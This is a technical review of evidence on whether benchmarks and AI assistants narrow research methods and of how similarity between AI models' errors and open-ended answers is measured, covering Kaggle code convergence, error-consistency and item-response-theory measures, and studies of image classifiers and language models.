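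Other sciences offer a rough comparison. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015 deep learning and AI have grown faster than overall research output in all four broad domains of science. Linear and logistic regression, which are older and easier to interpret, have stagnated or grown more slowly than research as a whole. Most medical and social research has no leaderboard, so deep learning can evidently spread without one, although its success on benchmarks may have built its reputation. In a field where nearly everyone used regression, deep learning may even have made methods more varied.

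There is less evidence about variety within deep learning. Koch and Peterson say there were essentially no major innovations in neural network design between 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, and 2021. Most current language models use this architecture. Their claim depends on which innovations count as major, and it leaves out differences in data and training that can make two transformers behave differently.

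### Research topics broadened, then levelled off

Counting topics instead of methods gives a different result. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, identified the AI papers in a preprint archive of 1.84 million articles. They used an algorithm to group words that tend to appear together into topics, and had 557 topics left after removing the generic ones.

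They then measured diversity in three ways. The first measure, balance, is higher when research is spread evenly across topics. The second, the Rao–Stirling index, also reflects how different the topics are. Both rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third, Weitzman's measure, depends only on the differences between topics, not on how many papers each has. It rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. Repeating the analysis with another definition of AI research and another topic algorithm gave a similar pattern, though in some versions diversity declined at the end.

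Topics therefore became more diverse while deep learning was taking over. The two findings are compatible because researchers can apply the same kind of network to medical scans, spam filters and self-driving cars. Topics associated with symbolic AI, the older rule-based approach, did decline. Klinger and colleagues interpret the plateau as a tendency towards narrowing, but by most of their measures the field stopped diversifying without becoming less diverse.

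They also compared papers that involved companies with papers that did not, using random samples of 1,000 from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. These papers focused more on deep learning, online recommendations and computer hardware, and less on health and ethics.

The contrast is weaker when individual organisations are compared. The researchers compared 188 of them, using papers from 2018 to 2020 and adjusting for how much each published. All twelve of their estimates based on balance and the Rao–Stirling index pointed to lower diversity in companies, but only three were more than two standard errors from zero. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Large companies also have more data, more computing power and different incentives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of benchmarks.

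### Ideas whose value appears later

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the main harm from benchmark-led research may not be visible for years. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Some bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Research ideas can also become useful for new purposes, but only if somebody keeps working on them. Benchmarks favour what already scores well, and so impose what Lotfi and colleagues call an "exaptation tax" on ideas that are not yet competitive.

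New methods also start at a disadvantage because established ones have benefited from years of tuning, training recipes and software. Researchers have to recreate much of this for a new method before they can compare the two fairly. A new method may therefore score poorly because less work has gone into it, even if the idea is good.

Machine translation is one of Lotfi and colleagues' main cases. Researchers were already experimenting with neural networks for translation in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Neural systems began to outperform them once computers, data and training methods had improved. Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation, and claim only that benchmarks can delay such shifts. Even the delay is hard to attribute to benchmarks, because the lack of suitable hardware and data would have held neural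 translation back however researchers evaluated it. Benchmarks may have reduced the number of people trying to improve it, but we do not know by how much.

Koch and Peterson's other main case is the turn from neural networks to support vector machines around 2000. They give the example of the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech. Its inventors published it in 1997, but it gained citations slowly for a decade before it was used in voice assistants. Koch and Peterson's history suggests, though, that benchmarks were only one reason researchers turned away from neural networks. Support vector machines also had attractive mathematical guarantees, while neural networks were slow to train and needed a lot of tuning. If researchers had cared more about theory and less about scores, they might have abandoned neural networks even faster.

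Expert opinion can narrow a field at least as severely as a leaderboard, as happened with neural networks before benchmarks became the rule. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which included a proof that simple neural networks could not solve a certain class of problems. Koch and Peterson describe neural network research as dead for decades afterwards.

Benchmarks can also overturn a mistaken consensus. Before the 1987 speech contest, theory-minded linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering". In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning also carried a lot of stigma, and that minds started to change only after striking results on a widely understood benchmark. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet.

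This is a strong reply to the claim that benchmarks simply protect the dominant method. But a benchmark can vindicate an unpopular method only once that method is good enough to win. Neural networks reached that point because a few researchers kept working on them through the years when they scored poorly. Lotfi and colleagues are concerned with whether ideas survive that earlier stage.

*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) makes the broader case for shared tests, attributing AI's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", the combination of shared data, shared code and open challenges. Anyone can check a new result and build on it immediately, which also makes it easier for outsiders to contribute. Lotfi and colleagues accept these benefits and want to keep benchmarks but supplement them.

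Donoho's argument is about the speed of progress, and speed can reduce variety. If every laboratory can copy the best method immediately, fewer will keep working on the second best. Donoho writes that the transition "erases memories of much that came before".

The other historical examples are also ambiguous. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, did not claim better results than existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it. Lotfi and colleagues use the case to show that evaluation can overlook an important idea. The paper's acceptance also shows that reviewers sometimes made exceptions to the rule about record scores.

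A deeper problem is that all the ideas in these examples survived. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to conservation, where nobody knows which extinct species would have proved essential. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some variety as a precaution, but it doesn't establish how much variety has been lost because of benchmarks. As evidence of narrowing, they cite Klinger and colleagues, whose topic measures mostly rise and then stagnate.

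### What AI assistants changed in programming contests

The most recent large study of variety in methods is Burtch's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which examines whether AI coding assistants have made entries to Kaggle contests more alike. Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and entrants in each contest work on the same task and compete on a leaderboard. The main sample contains 61,565 public code submissions by 28,926 people to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

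He began with the random seed. Programmers usually consider its value unimportant, and many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Over the whole period, 62% of the submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once. In May 2026, 91.9% did.

According to Burtch's regression, the share rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (He reports the later rate as 0.92, but in the regression 0.92 is the increase in the rate.) The share of 42 also exceeded 70% in early 2026 in a sample of machine-learning code from GitHub, where programmers publish their work.

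The choice of seed is weak evidence of how people solve problems, so Burtch compared whole programs in two ways. One measure compares the literal text of the code, such as variable and function names. The other uses a neural network that places programs close together if they do similar things. As a check, he wrote 25 test programs combining five machine-learning methods with five naming styles. The text measure grouped them by naming style and the neural network grouped them by method, as intended. He removed comments and masked the seeds before any comparison.

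For each contest, he calculated the average distance between submissions and the number of independent directions in which they varied. He used only each contestant's last submission before the deadline. The table shows how the monthly trends changed after ChatGPT's release. Negative numbers mean that submissions were becoming more alike relative to the earlier trend.

| Variety within a contest | Change in monthly trend | 95% confidence interval |
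|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Distance between approaches | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 |
| Directions of variation in text | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Directions of variation in approach | 0.044 | −0.019 to 0.106 |

The code became more alike as text, but Burtch found no significant change in approach. The convergence was strongest in variable names, the choice of software libraries, and routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. The commands that select a machine-learning algorithm did not converge. The most unusual submissions remained as distinctive as before.

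Among people who had taken part before ChatGPT's release, the text of submissions also became more alike, while their approaches differed about as much as before. The arrival of beginners who rely on AI therefore does not explain the result.

The number of directions provides stronger evidence that approaches stayed diverse than the distance between approaches does. Over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the confidence interval for the distance between approaches includes a fall of up to about 16% relative to the earlier trend. The distance between texts fell by about 9%, so this measure alone cannot rule out a similar convergence in approach. The trend in the number of directions is more precise, and its confidence interval includes a loss of at most about 3%.

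Burtch also trained a program to recognise comments written by AI, and it flagged about 17% of submissions by mid-2026. This probably understates AI use, since people can delete or rewrite the comments. Contests with more flagged submissions had more similar text and somewhat more similar approaches on the distance measure, though the effect on approaches was about half as large. The abstract's claim of "no evidence" of convergence in approach is therefore slightly too strong.

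The study tests the effect of AI assistants by comparing submissions before and after ChatGPT. This comparison cannot show the effect of leaderboards, because contestants competed on them in both periods. However, between 2019 and late 2022, submissions did not become significantly more alike on any of the four measures, even though contestants were competing for the same scores. Contests usually reward only the best few entries, which gives contestants a reason to try something different that people writing routine business software may not have.

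Burtch suggests that people keep some decisions for themselves and leave others to the assistant. A contestant might ask for a particular algorithm without saying what to call the variables, so the algorithms stay varied while the names converge. He expects approaches to converge too if people start leaving them to AI.

An AI research agent, a system that plans and runs experiments by itself, might make all these decisions. If Burtch is right, agents that use the same model and pursue the same metric should tend to choose similar approaches. Giving them different starting instructions might help, but in the software experiments described earlier, varying the prompt style affected shared failures much less than using different models did. This is only indirect evidence, because those experiments didn't measure the variety of research ideas.

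### Similar entries and overfitting

Kaggle contests also offer a way to check whether similar methods fail together. During a contest, the leaderboard shows scores on a public test set, but a private test set decides the final ranking. A model that does well on the public set but worse on the private one is probably overfitted, meaning it is tuned to peculiarities of the public data.

Burtch compared the similarity of submissions with the drop from public to private scores in 129 contests. He measured similarity from published code, and the drop only from teams that had published none, so no submission counted towards both. Contests with more similar submissions had larger drops on average. The relationship was strongest where the drops were largest and absent in the median contest. Severe collective drops were about twice as common among the contests with the most similar submissions.

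This fits the idea that uniformity usually does little harm but makes occasional large failures more likely. However, the comparison is between contests with different tasks. Burtch controlled for each contest's number of teams, prize, year and description, but other differences may remain. For example, a contest with little data might allow only a few sensible approaches and also make the public scores unreliable. Its submissions would then be similar and its scores would drop, without one causing the other.

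The result also provides little evidence about AI assistants, because changes over time account for only 7% of the variation between contests in textual similarity and 3% of the variation in similarity of approach. It does not show which kind of similarity matters, either. Similarity of approach predicted larger drops slightly better than textual similarity did, but contests that scored high on one usually scored high on the other, and neither effect was statistically significant when both were included in the same analysis.

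## How similarity between models is measured

Different ways of comparing models' answers give different results, as Burtch's two ways of comparing programs did. Some common measures also give high similarity scores to models that are alike only in that they tend to get the same questions wrong.

### Scores for right and wrong answers

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong. It rises with accuracy even for unrelated models, so it cannot show whether accurate models are unusually similar.

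To remove this effect, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which they used to compare image classifiers with people. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of two models, independent models would agree at the rate

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency compares this with the observed agreement, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

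It is 0 for independent models, 1 for models that succeed and fail on exactly the same questions, and negative for models that agree less often than chance predicts.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that when two models are equally accurate, a κ of 0.25 is what you would get if one copied a quarter of the other's results and produced the rest independently. This interpretation fails when their accuracies differ. A model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time cannot have a κ above 0.15, however similarly they work. Even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, so a small test cannot reliably show which of several pairs of models is most alike.

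Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives. If one model misreads a handwritten digit as a four and another misreads it as a nine, the measure counts that as agreement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. Their baseline is random guessing among the wrong options, which gives 33% agreement on four-option questions and 12.7% on a harder test where most questions have ten options.

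This measure doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong. Two models that are both wrong on one question in a thousand, and always give the same wrong answer, score higher than two that are both wrong on one in five but give different wrong answers.

Random guessing is also too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. For *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk gave language models 3,202 four-option questions that students had already answered. When the smallest model was wrong, it chose the students' most popular wrong option 52% of the time, the next most popular 33% of the time and the least popular 16% of the time. Two models that independently chose at these rates would pick the same wrong option on at least 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Larger models chose the most popular wrong option in up to 59% of their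 errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that both adjusts for accuracy and distinguishes between wrong answers. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, which also shows how confident the model is. The observed and expected agreement become

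c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1).

Here p₁(o) is the probability that model 1 gives to option o, p̄₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option, and k is the number of options. CAPA then combines the two in the same way as κ.

Using probabilities avoids some misleading results. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different answers although they are almost identical. But c_obs is the chance that two answers drawn at random from these probabilities would match, so models that spread their probability across several options get low scores even if they are copies. For example, two identical models that give the correct option 70% and each of three wrong options 10% on every question have a CAPA score of zero. Like Kim and colleagues' baseline,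 CAPA also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can correlate residuals, the differences between each answer and a reference value. Kim and colleagues did this with ratings of how well a résumé suited a job, subtracting a human rating from each model's. But when two models are compared this way, any error in the human rating enters both residuals. If human errors vary as much as each model's and all the errors are unrelated, the residuals will still have a correlation of 0.5.

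Residuals also work for right and wrong answers. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the reference value is the model's predicted probability of success. The result depends on the information used to make the prediction.

### Agreement without dependence

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right. On the other half, each model independently has a 60% chance of being right. Both are then right on 68% of all questions and both are wrong on 8%, so their results match on 76%.

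The two models' accuracies alone predict 68% agreement (0.8² + 0.2²), but their actual agreement is 76%, so error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. The models are connected only in that the same questions are hard for both. This variation in difficulty produces the extra agreement, as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. The table gives the other measures for the same two models, assuming that they choose at random among the wrong options when they fail.

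| Measure | Score of the two models | Score if independent, by the measure's own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76% | 68% |
| Error consistency | 0.25 | 0 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 33% | 33% |
| CAPA | 0.15 | 0 |
| Correlation of residuals, predicting from accuracy alone | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correlation of residuals, predicting from accuracy and difficulty | 0 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues' measure gives the right result here, but only because the example makes all wrong options equally tempting.

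Suppose instead that every question is equally hard and one model copies a quarter of the other's results. The models are both right on 68% of questions and both wrong on 8%. These totals are the same as in the example without copying, so no formula based on them alone can distinguish copying from shared difficulty. Telling the two apart requires results from more models or outside knowledge of the questions.

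### Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers

Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Jo and colleagues used it as a null model for language models. In its basic form,

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If aᵢ is 1 and dᵢ is 0.25, a model with ability 0 has a 60% chance of success and one with ability 1 has an 89% chance.

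The null model assumes that once ability and difficulty are known, one model's result doesn't help predict another's. Jo and colleagues fitted these values, subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results, and correlated the differences between pairs of models. A positive correlation means two models agree more than ability and difficulty can explain.

They applied the method to results from two leaderboards, one covering 72 language models on MMLU and the other covering 451 models, mostly ones with public parameters, on 11,994 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. They found substantial excess correlation under each of three null models that leave out item difficulty, including those of Kim and Goel and their colleagues. Adding difficulty greatly reduced the estimates, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

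Tempting wrong options do not explain the difference between these results. Jo and colleagues fitted a separate difficulty for each answer option in their main analysis, and their results hardly changed when they used one difficulty per question instead.

The difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so a "hard" question is one that many of these models get wrong. If the models all share a weakness, the method will count it as difficulty rather than similarity. The results therefore don't establish that language models are much less alike than earlier work suggested.

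Jo and colleagues examined this possibility with their income predictors. When they fitted the null model to the 40 random forests alone, it showed almost no excess correlation, because "difficult" then meant difficult for random forests. The correlation emerged as they added the logistic regressions, the neural networks and finally 25 artificial models that succeeded at random. Similarly, OpenAI's language models appeared unrelated when analysed alone, but correlated when models from other companies were included. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models are alike.

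The artificial models are a less convincing part of this experiment. They fail at random, so no question is harder for them than any other. With enough of them in the analysis, the difficulty estimates move closer together, and failures on hard questions start to look like monoculture. Jo and colleagues include them to illustrate an extreme case. In practice, any added models should be ones that people might use.

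### Why a flexible null model explains everything

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement. They sort questions by which models answer them correctly. In the worked example, this gives four types of question: both models are right on 68%, only the first on 12%, only the second on 12%, and neither on 8%. Within each type, each model is either always right or always wrong, so no correlation remains. With m models, there are at most 2ᵐ types.

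Such a null model fits perfectly but only reproduces the data. Jo and colleagues prove that as null models fit the data more closely, the average excess correlation between any two of the models being compared approaches zero. They saw this happen with more realistic null models, which described each language model by up to 64 separate abilities instead of one.

Another of their theorems explains why varied data help. When models or questions are very similar, many different combinations of ability and difficulty fit the results almost equally well, which leaves the analyst a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as difficulty. The theorem limits how far apart these combinations can be. The limit is proportional to 1/√h, where h measures variety in the least varied direction, so cutting h to a quarter doubles the limit.

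### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Evaluators who don't account for question difficulty will mistake shared failures on hard questions for monoculture. But accounting for difficulty may cause them to miss a weakness that all the models share. For example, if every digit-recognition model fails on crossed sevens, the method will classify crossed sevens as difficult, even though people read them easily.

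The measured correlation between models' errors can depend heavily on whether each model's average error on each question is subtracted first. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Each model answered each of 529 questions about 350 times. After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question in each run, the errors in its separate answers were almost uncorrelated. Without this adjustment, errors had a correlation across questions of 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from two different models.

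Fortuna and Bertalanič say their data do not identify why the models make the same mistakes. The models may have learned them from similar text, the questions may be misleading, or the answer key may be wrong. The researchers checked the answer key and flagged 5.5% of questions, but removing these changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. A faulty answer key is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the other two explanations remain possible.

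Researchers can check whether the questions that are hard for models are also hard for people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of medical, English and university entrance exam questions from the answers of more than 20 language models, then compared it with the difficulty for human candidates. These estimates matched the human results even less well than the models' direct predictions of how hard each question would be for students, which had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the human results. Many questions that people found hard were trivial for the models.

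This suggests that difficulty for language models is partly a product of how they work. But if most models answer nearly every question correctly, there are few errors from which to estimate difficulty, which would weaken the correlation. People are also not a fully independent reference, because Liu and colleagues found that models and students often choose the same wrong options. Those options may be tempting to anyone, or the models may have learned common human mistakes from their training text.

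A company that only wants to know how often its two models fail together doesn't need any of this, because it can count the questions that both get wrong.

Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to start by choosing a varied and representative set of models and questions, taking account of who built the models and how. Evaluators should then use theory, not the data, to decide which kinds of agreement to treat as expected. The null model could allow for ability alone, or also for question difficulty or a shared architecture. Evaluators should repeat the analysis with every null model they consider reasonable and, if the conclusion changes, look for the reason.

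Jo and colleagues followed this advice by estimating two abilities for each language model instead of one. On the MMLU data, the models fell roughly along a single line from weak to strong, which may mean there is no monoculture or that the models are too similar to reveal it. On the MMLU-Pro data, they formed two clusters, which matched the models' developers and families better than the subjects of the questions. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture, because they do not accept shared origin as a reason to expect agreement. Another evaluator could object that the clusters reflect real specialisms that the subject categories do not capture.

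### Comparing open-ended text

Jo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a suitable null model would be for stories, advice and other free text. Researchers usually compare such texts with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

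cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

A score between these extremes is hard to interpret without a baseline. The 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind* argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was the similarity between answers to different prompts, which is typically about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score well above that baseline, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

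They propose a stricter baseline of paired answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. The median similarity score for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. The original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains beyond this baseline.

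The stricter baseline also has a weakness. It comes from models' answers, so any style that models share when writing about the same topic would raise it and hide part of the similarity. Human answers would help show whether this happens, but when Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set from paid online participants, they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Embedding similarity also only partly tracks how similar people find two answers in meaning, and barely tracks how similar they find them in form. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of answers separately for similarity of meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they are written). Embedding similarity correlated with the meaning ratings at 0.42 and with the form ratings at 0.14, which was not statistically significant.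 Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61.

The ratings for form depended largely on length, headings and lists, which barely affected the embeddings. One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it three out of five for meaning and one out of five for form. Similarity in meaning and in form both contributed to how alike people found the answers overall, but meaning counted for more.

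A single similarity measure can give the wrong impression of a trend. Among models released between 2024 and 2026, the average distance between different models' answers fell by 10% when Qiu and colleagues used embeddings of whole answers, but rose by 9.6% when they matched sentences.

They used 25 measures in all, covering features such as vocabulary, grammar and opening phrases. To put these on a common scale, they calculated

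N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within).

D_within is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt. D_between is the average distance between answers from two different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the average distance between answers picked at random from all models and prompts. N is 1 if different models' answers are as close together as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

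For embeddings of whole answers, the three distances were 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so N was 0.91. If each model became more repetitive and the distance within a model fell to 0.05, N would drop to 0.85 even though the models had moved no further apart. Qiu and colleagues therefore track the distances within and between models separately when they study change over time.

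## How alike today's models are

Researchers first studied how alike real models are by comparing image classifiers, and later compared language models. In almost every case, the models agree more than independent models would. How much more depends on the task and the baseline. Several of the best-known results come from language models that are now about two years old.

### Image classifiers

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet and many of its successors. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. These averages correspond to an error consistency of about 0.6. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. If each model had the average accuracy of 75.6% and made errors independently,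 either outcome would practically never happen.

This similarity makes benchmark scores more reliable when many models are tested on the same images. Developers have used the same ImageNet test images for years, so some models could have reached the top by luck. One model's score on 50,000 images is usually within 0.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, but if developers test enough unrelated models, a few will score well above their true accuracy. This is less likely with similar models, because they get lucky on the same images. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models developers could test and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The usual formula, which ignores similarity, guarantees this for 257,397 models. Allowing for the observed similarity raised the figure about fourfold.

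Both figures assume that developers fix their models before seeing any test results. In practice, developers learn from earlier scores, which makes overfitting easier. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity between models can reduce overfitting in that case too, and they offer it as one of several reasons why the better ImageNet models also did better on newly collected images. A lack of variety may therefore have kept the benchmark useful for longer.

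They also ran an automatic search over network designs for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, which gives a small test of whether picking high scorers makes a group more alike. Twenty designs drawn at random from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%. The 20 designs that the search ranked highest averaged 96.9% and 97.6%. Error consistency works out at about 0.6 in both groups, so selection made no visible difference. However, the selection was weak, because the groups' average accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

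A weaker model is still worth consulting if it is often right where a stronger one is wrong. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) measured how often this happened among the same 66 classifiers. In every pair, only the weaker model was right on fewer than 9% of images, and in about three quarters of pairs the figure was below 5%. For two independent models of average accuracy, it would be 18%.

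Geirhos and colleagues also compared networks with people, using silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the 16 networks were more consistent with one another than people were. On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.71 with each other, but each scored only about 0.07 with people. Networks from the same design family were somewhat more alike than networks from different families, but the differences were small compared with the overall level of consistency.

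The human results make it harder to attribute the networks' shared errors to difficult images. If the pictures were hard for any observer, people and networks would have made the same errors too, but they shared hardly any on the line drawings and the mixed pictures. All 16 networks had been trained on ImageNet, which contained nothing like these pictures.

Training models differently makes their errors more varied. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of image models, ranging from pairs that differed only in their random starting values to pairs trained on different datasets. The more the training differed, the more often exactly one of the two models was right.

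### Language models on multiple-choice tests

The largest measurements for language models come from Kim and colleagues. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. On HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, 71 models answered the MMLU questions, and the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than guessing would produce. The newest models that Kim and colleagues name date from late 2024.

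These gaps overstate the similarity, because random guessing is too low a baseline. Liu and colleagues' exam questions imply a baseline of 40% or more. A sizeable gap would remain on HELM even with that baseline, if HELM's wrong options are about as tempting as those in the exam questions. Jo and colleagues' estimates, which allow for item difficulty, are lower, and this is another reason for caution.

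Some pairs were so alike that they must have had more in common than similar training. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose different wrong options on only about four of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Buying both as a safeguard would have added almost no protection.

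Kim and colleagues used regressions to find which pairs of models agree most. The table gives the rates of agreement on wrong answers that the regressions imply. "More accurate" means that both models are one standard deviation above the average in accuracy.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 40% | 60% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 46% | 62% |
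| Average accuracy, same company and architecture | 54% | no data |
| More accurate, different companies | 45% | 74% |

On HELM, the correlation between models' errors was associated far more with their accuracy than with a shared developer. On Hugging Face, where many models are adaptations of a few open ones, a shared architecture mattered more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited jobs. More accurate models again had more strongly correlated errors, while sharing a developer had no statistically significant effect.

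Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of the link between accuracy and agreement on errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, and all the models give the truly correct answer to those questions. The test then counts these answers as shared errors on which the models agree perfectly. Suppose also that when two models make a real mistake on the same question, they choose the same option half the time. A weak pair that shares real mistakes on 27% of questions will appear to agree on 55% of its shared errors, while a strong pair that shares real mistakes on only 3% will appear to agree on 75%. The strong pair looks more alike although its real mistakes are no more similar. Kim and colleagues raise the related problem that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, which would make better models more likely to choose them.

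Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their CAPA measure. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. To exclude direct copying, they compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend also appeared within individual subjects and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Replacing the transformer with a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

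Confidence might account for part of this result. CAPA gives low scores to models that spread their probability over several options, which weak models are more likely to do on hard questions. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, so confidence is unlikely to explain everything. But the trend was clearest with CAPA, so confidence may still contribute. They also found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. That is a weaker check than estimating each question's difficulty, as Jo and colleagues did.

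Both studies compare strong models with weak ones, so neither measures change over time. Kim and colleagues reasonably infer that newer models may be converging, because newer models tend to be more accurate. Goel and colleagues published in February 2025, so their data don't cover models released after that.

Models whose errors are more strongly correlated can still give the same wrong answer less often. If two weak models are both wrong on 25% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of these, a user who asks both will get the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Two better models might both be wrong on 7% of questions and agree on 70% of those, so the user would get the same wrong answer about 5% of the time. The user of the better models gets fewer false confirmations but is less likely to catch an error by asking the second model.

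### Answers to open-ended prompts

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, selected from those people had typed into a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model and describe 25 models in detail, the newest from early 2025.

Answers from the same model were very repetitive, with an average embedding similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and prompt. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81. Both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases.

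Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline is a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, the score for two answers with different ideas. The least similar models in Jiang and colleagues' comparison scored about the same as this baseline, and the most similar scored clearly higher. Jiang and colleagues describe the much lower similarity of answers to different prompts as only a reference for the scale.

They also pooled all the answers to a prompt, picked out the 50 most similar and found that about eight models, on average, had produced them. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. If it made no difference which model gave an answer, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 of the 25 models would appear. The models therefore overlap a good deal but remain partly distinguishable.

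The paper's best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues describe two visible clusters of answers, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and label what each compared time to. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 90.2% of answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

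Fifteen newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI then received a nearly identical prompt, and the river appeared in 80.5% of their answers. This may not be a real gain in variety, because some models listed several metaphors, and the river's share was 85.1% among answers that gave only one. The wording of the prompt also differed slightly, and the two sets had no models in common.

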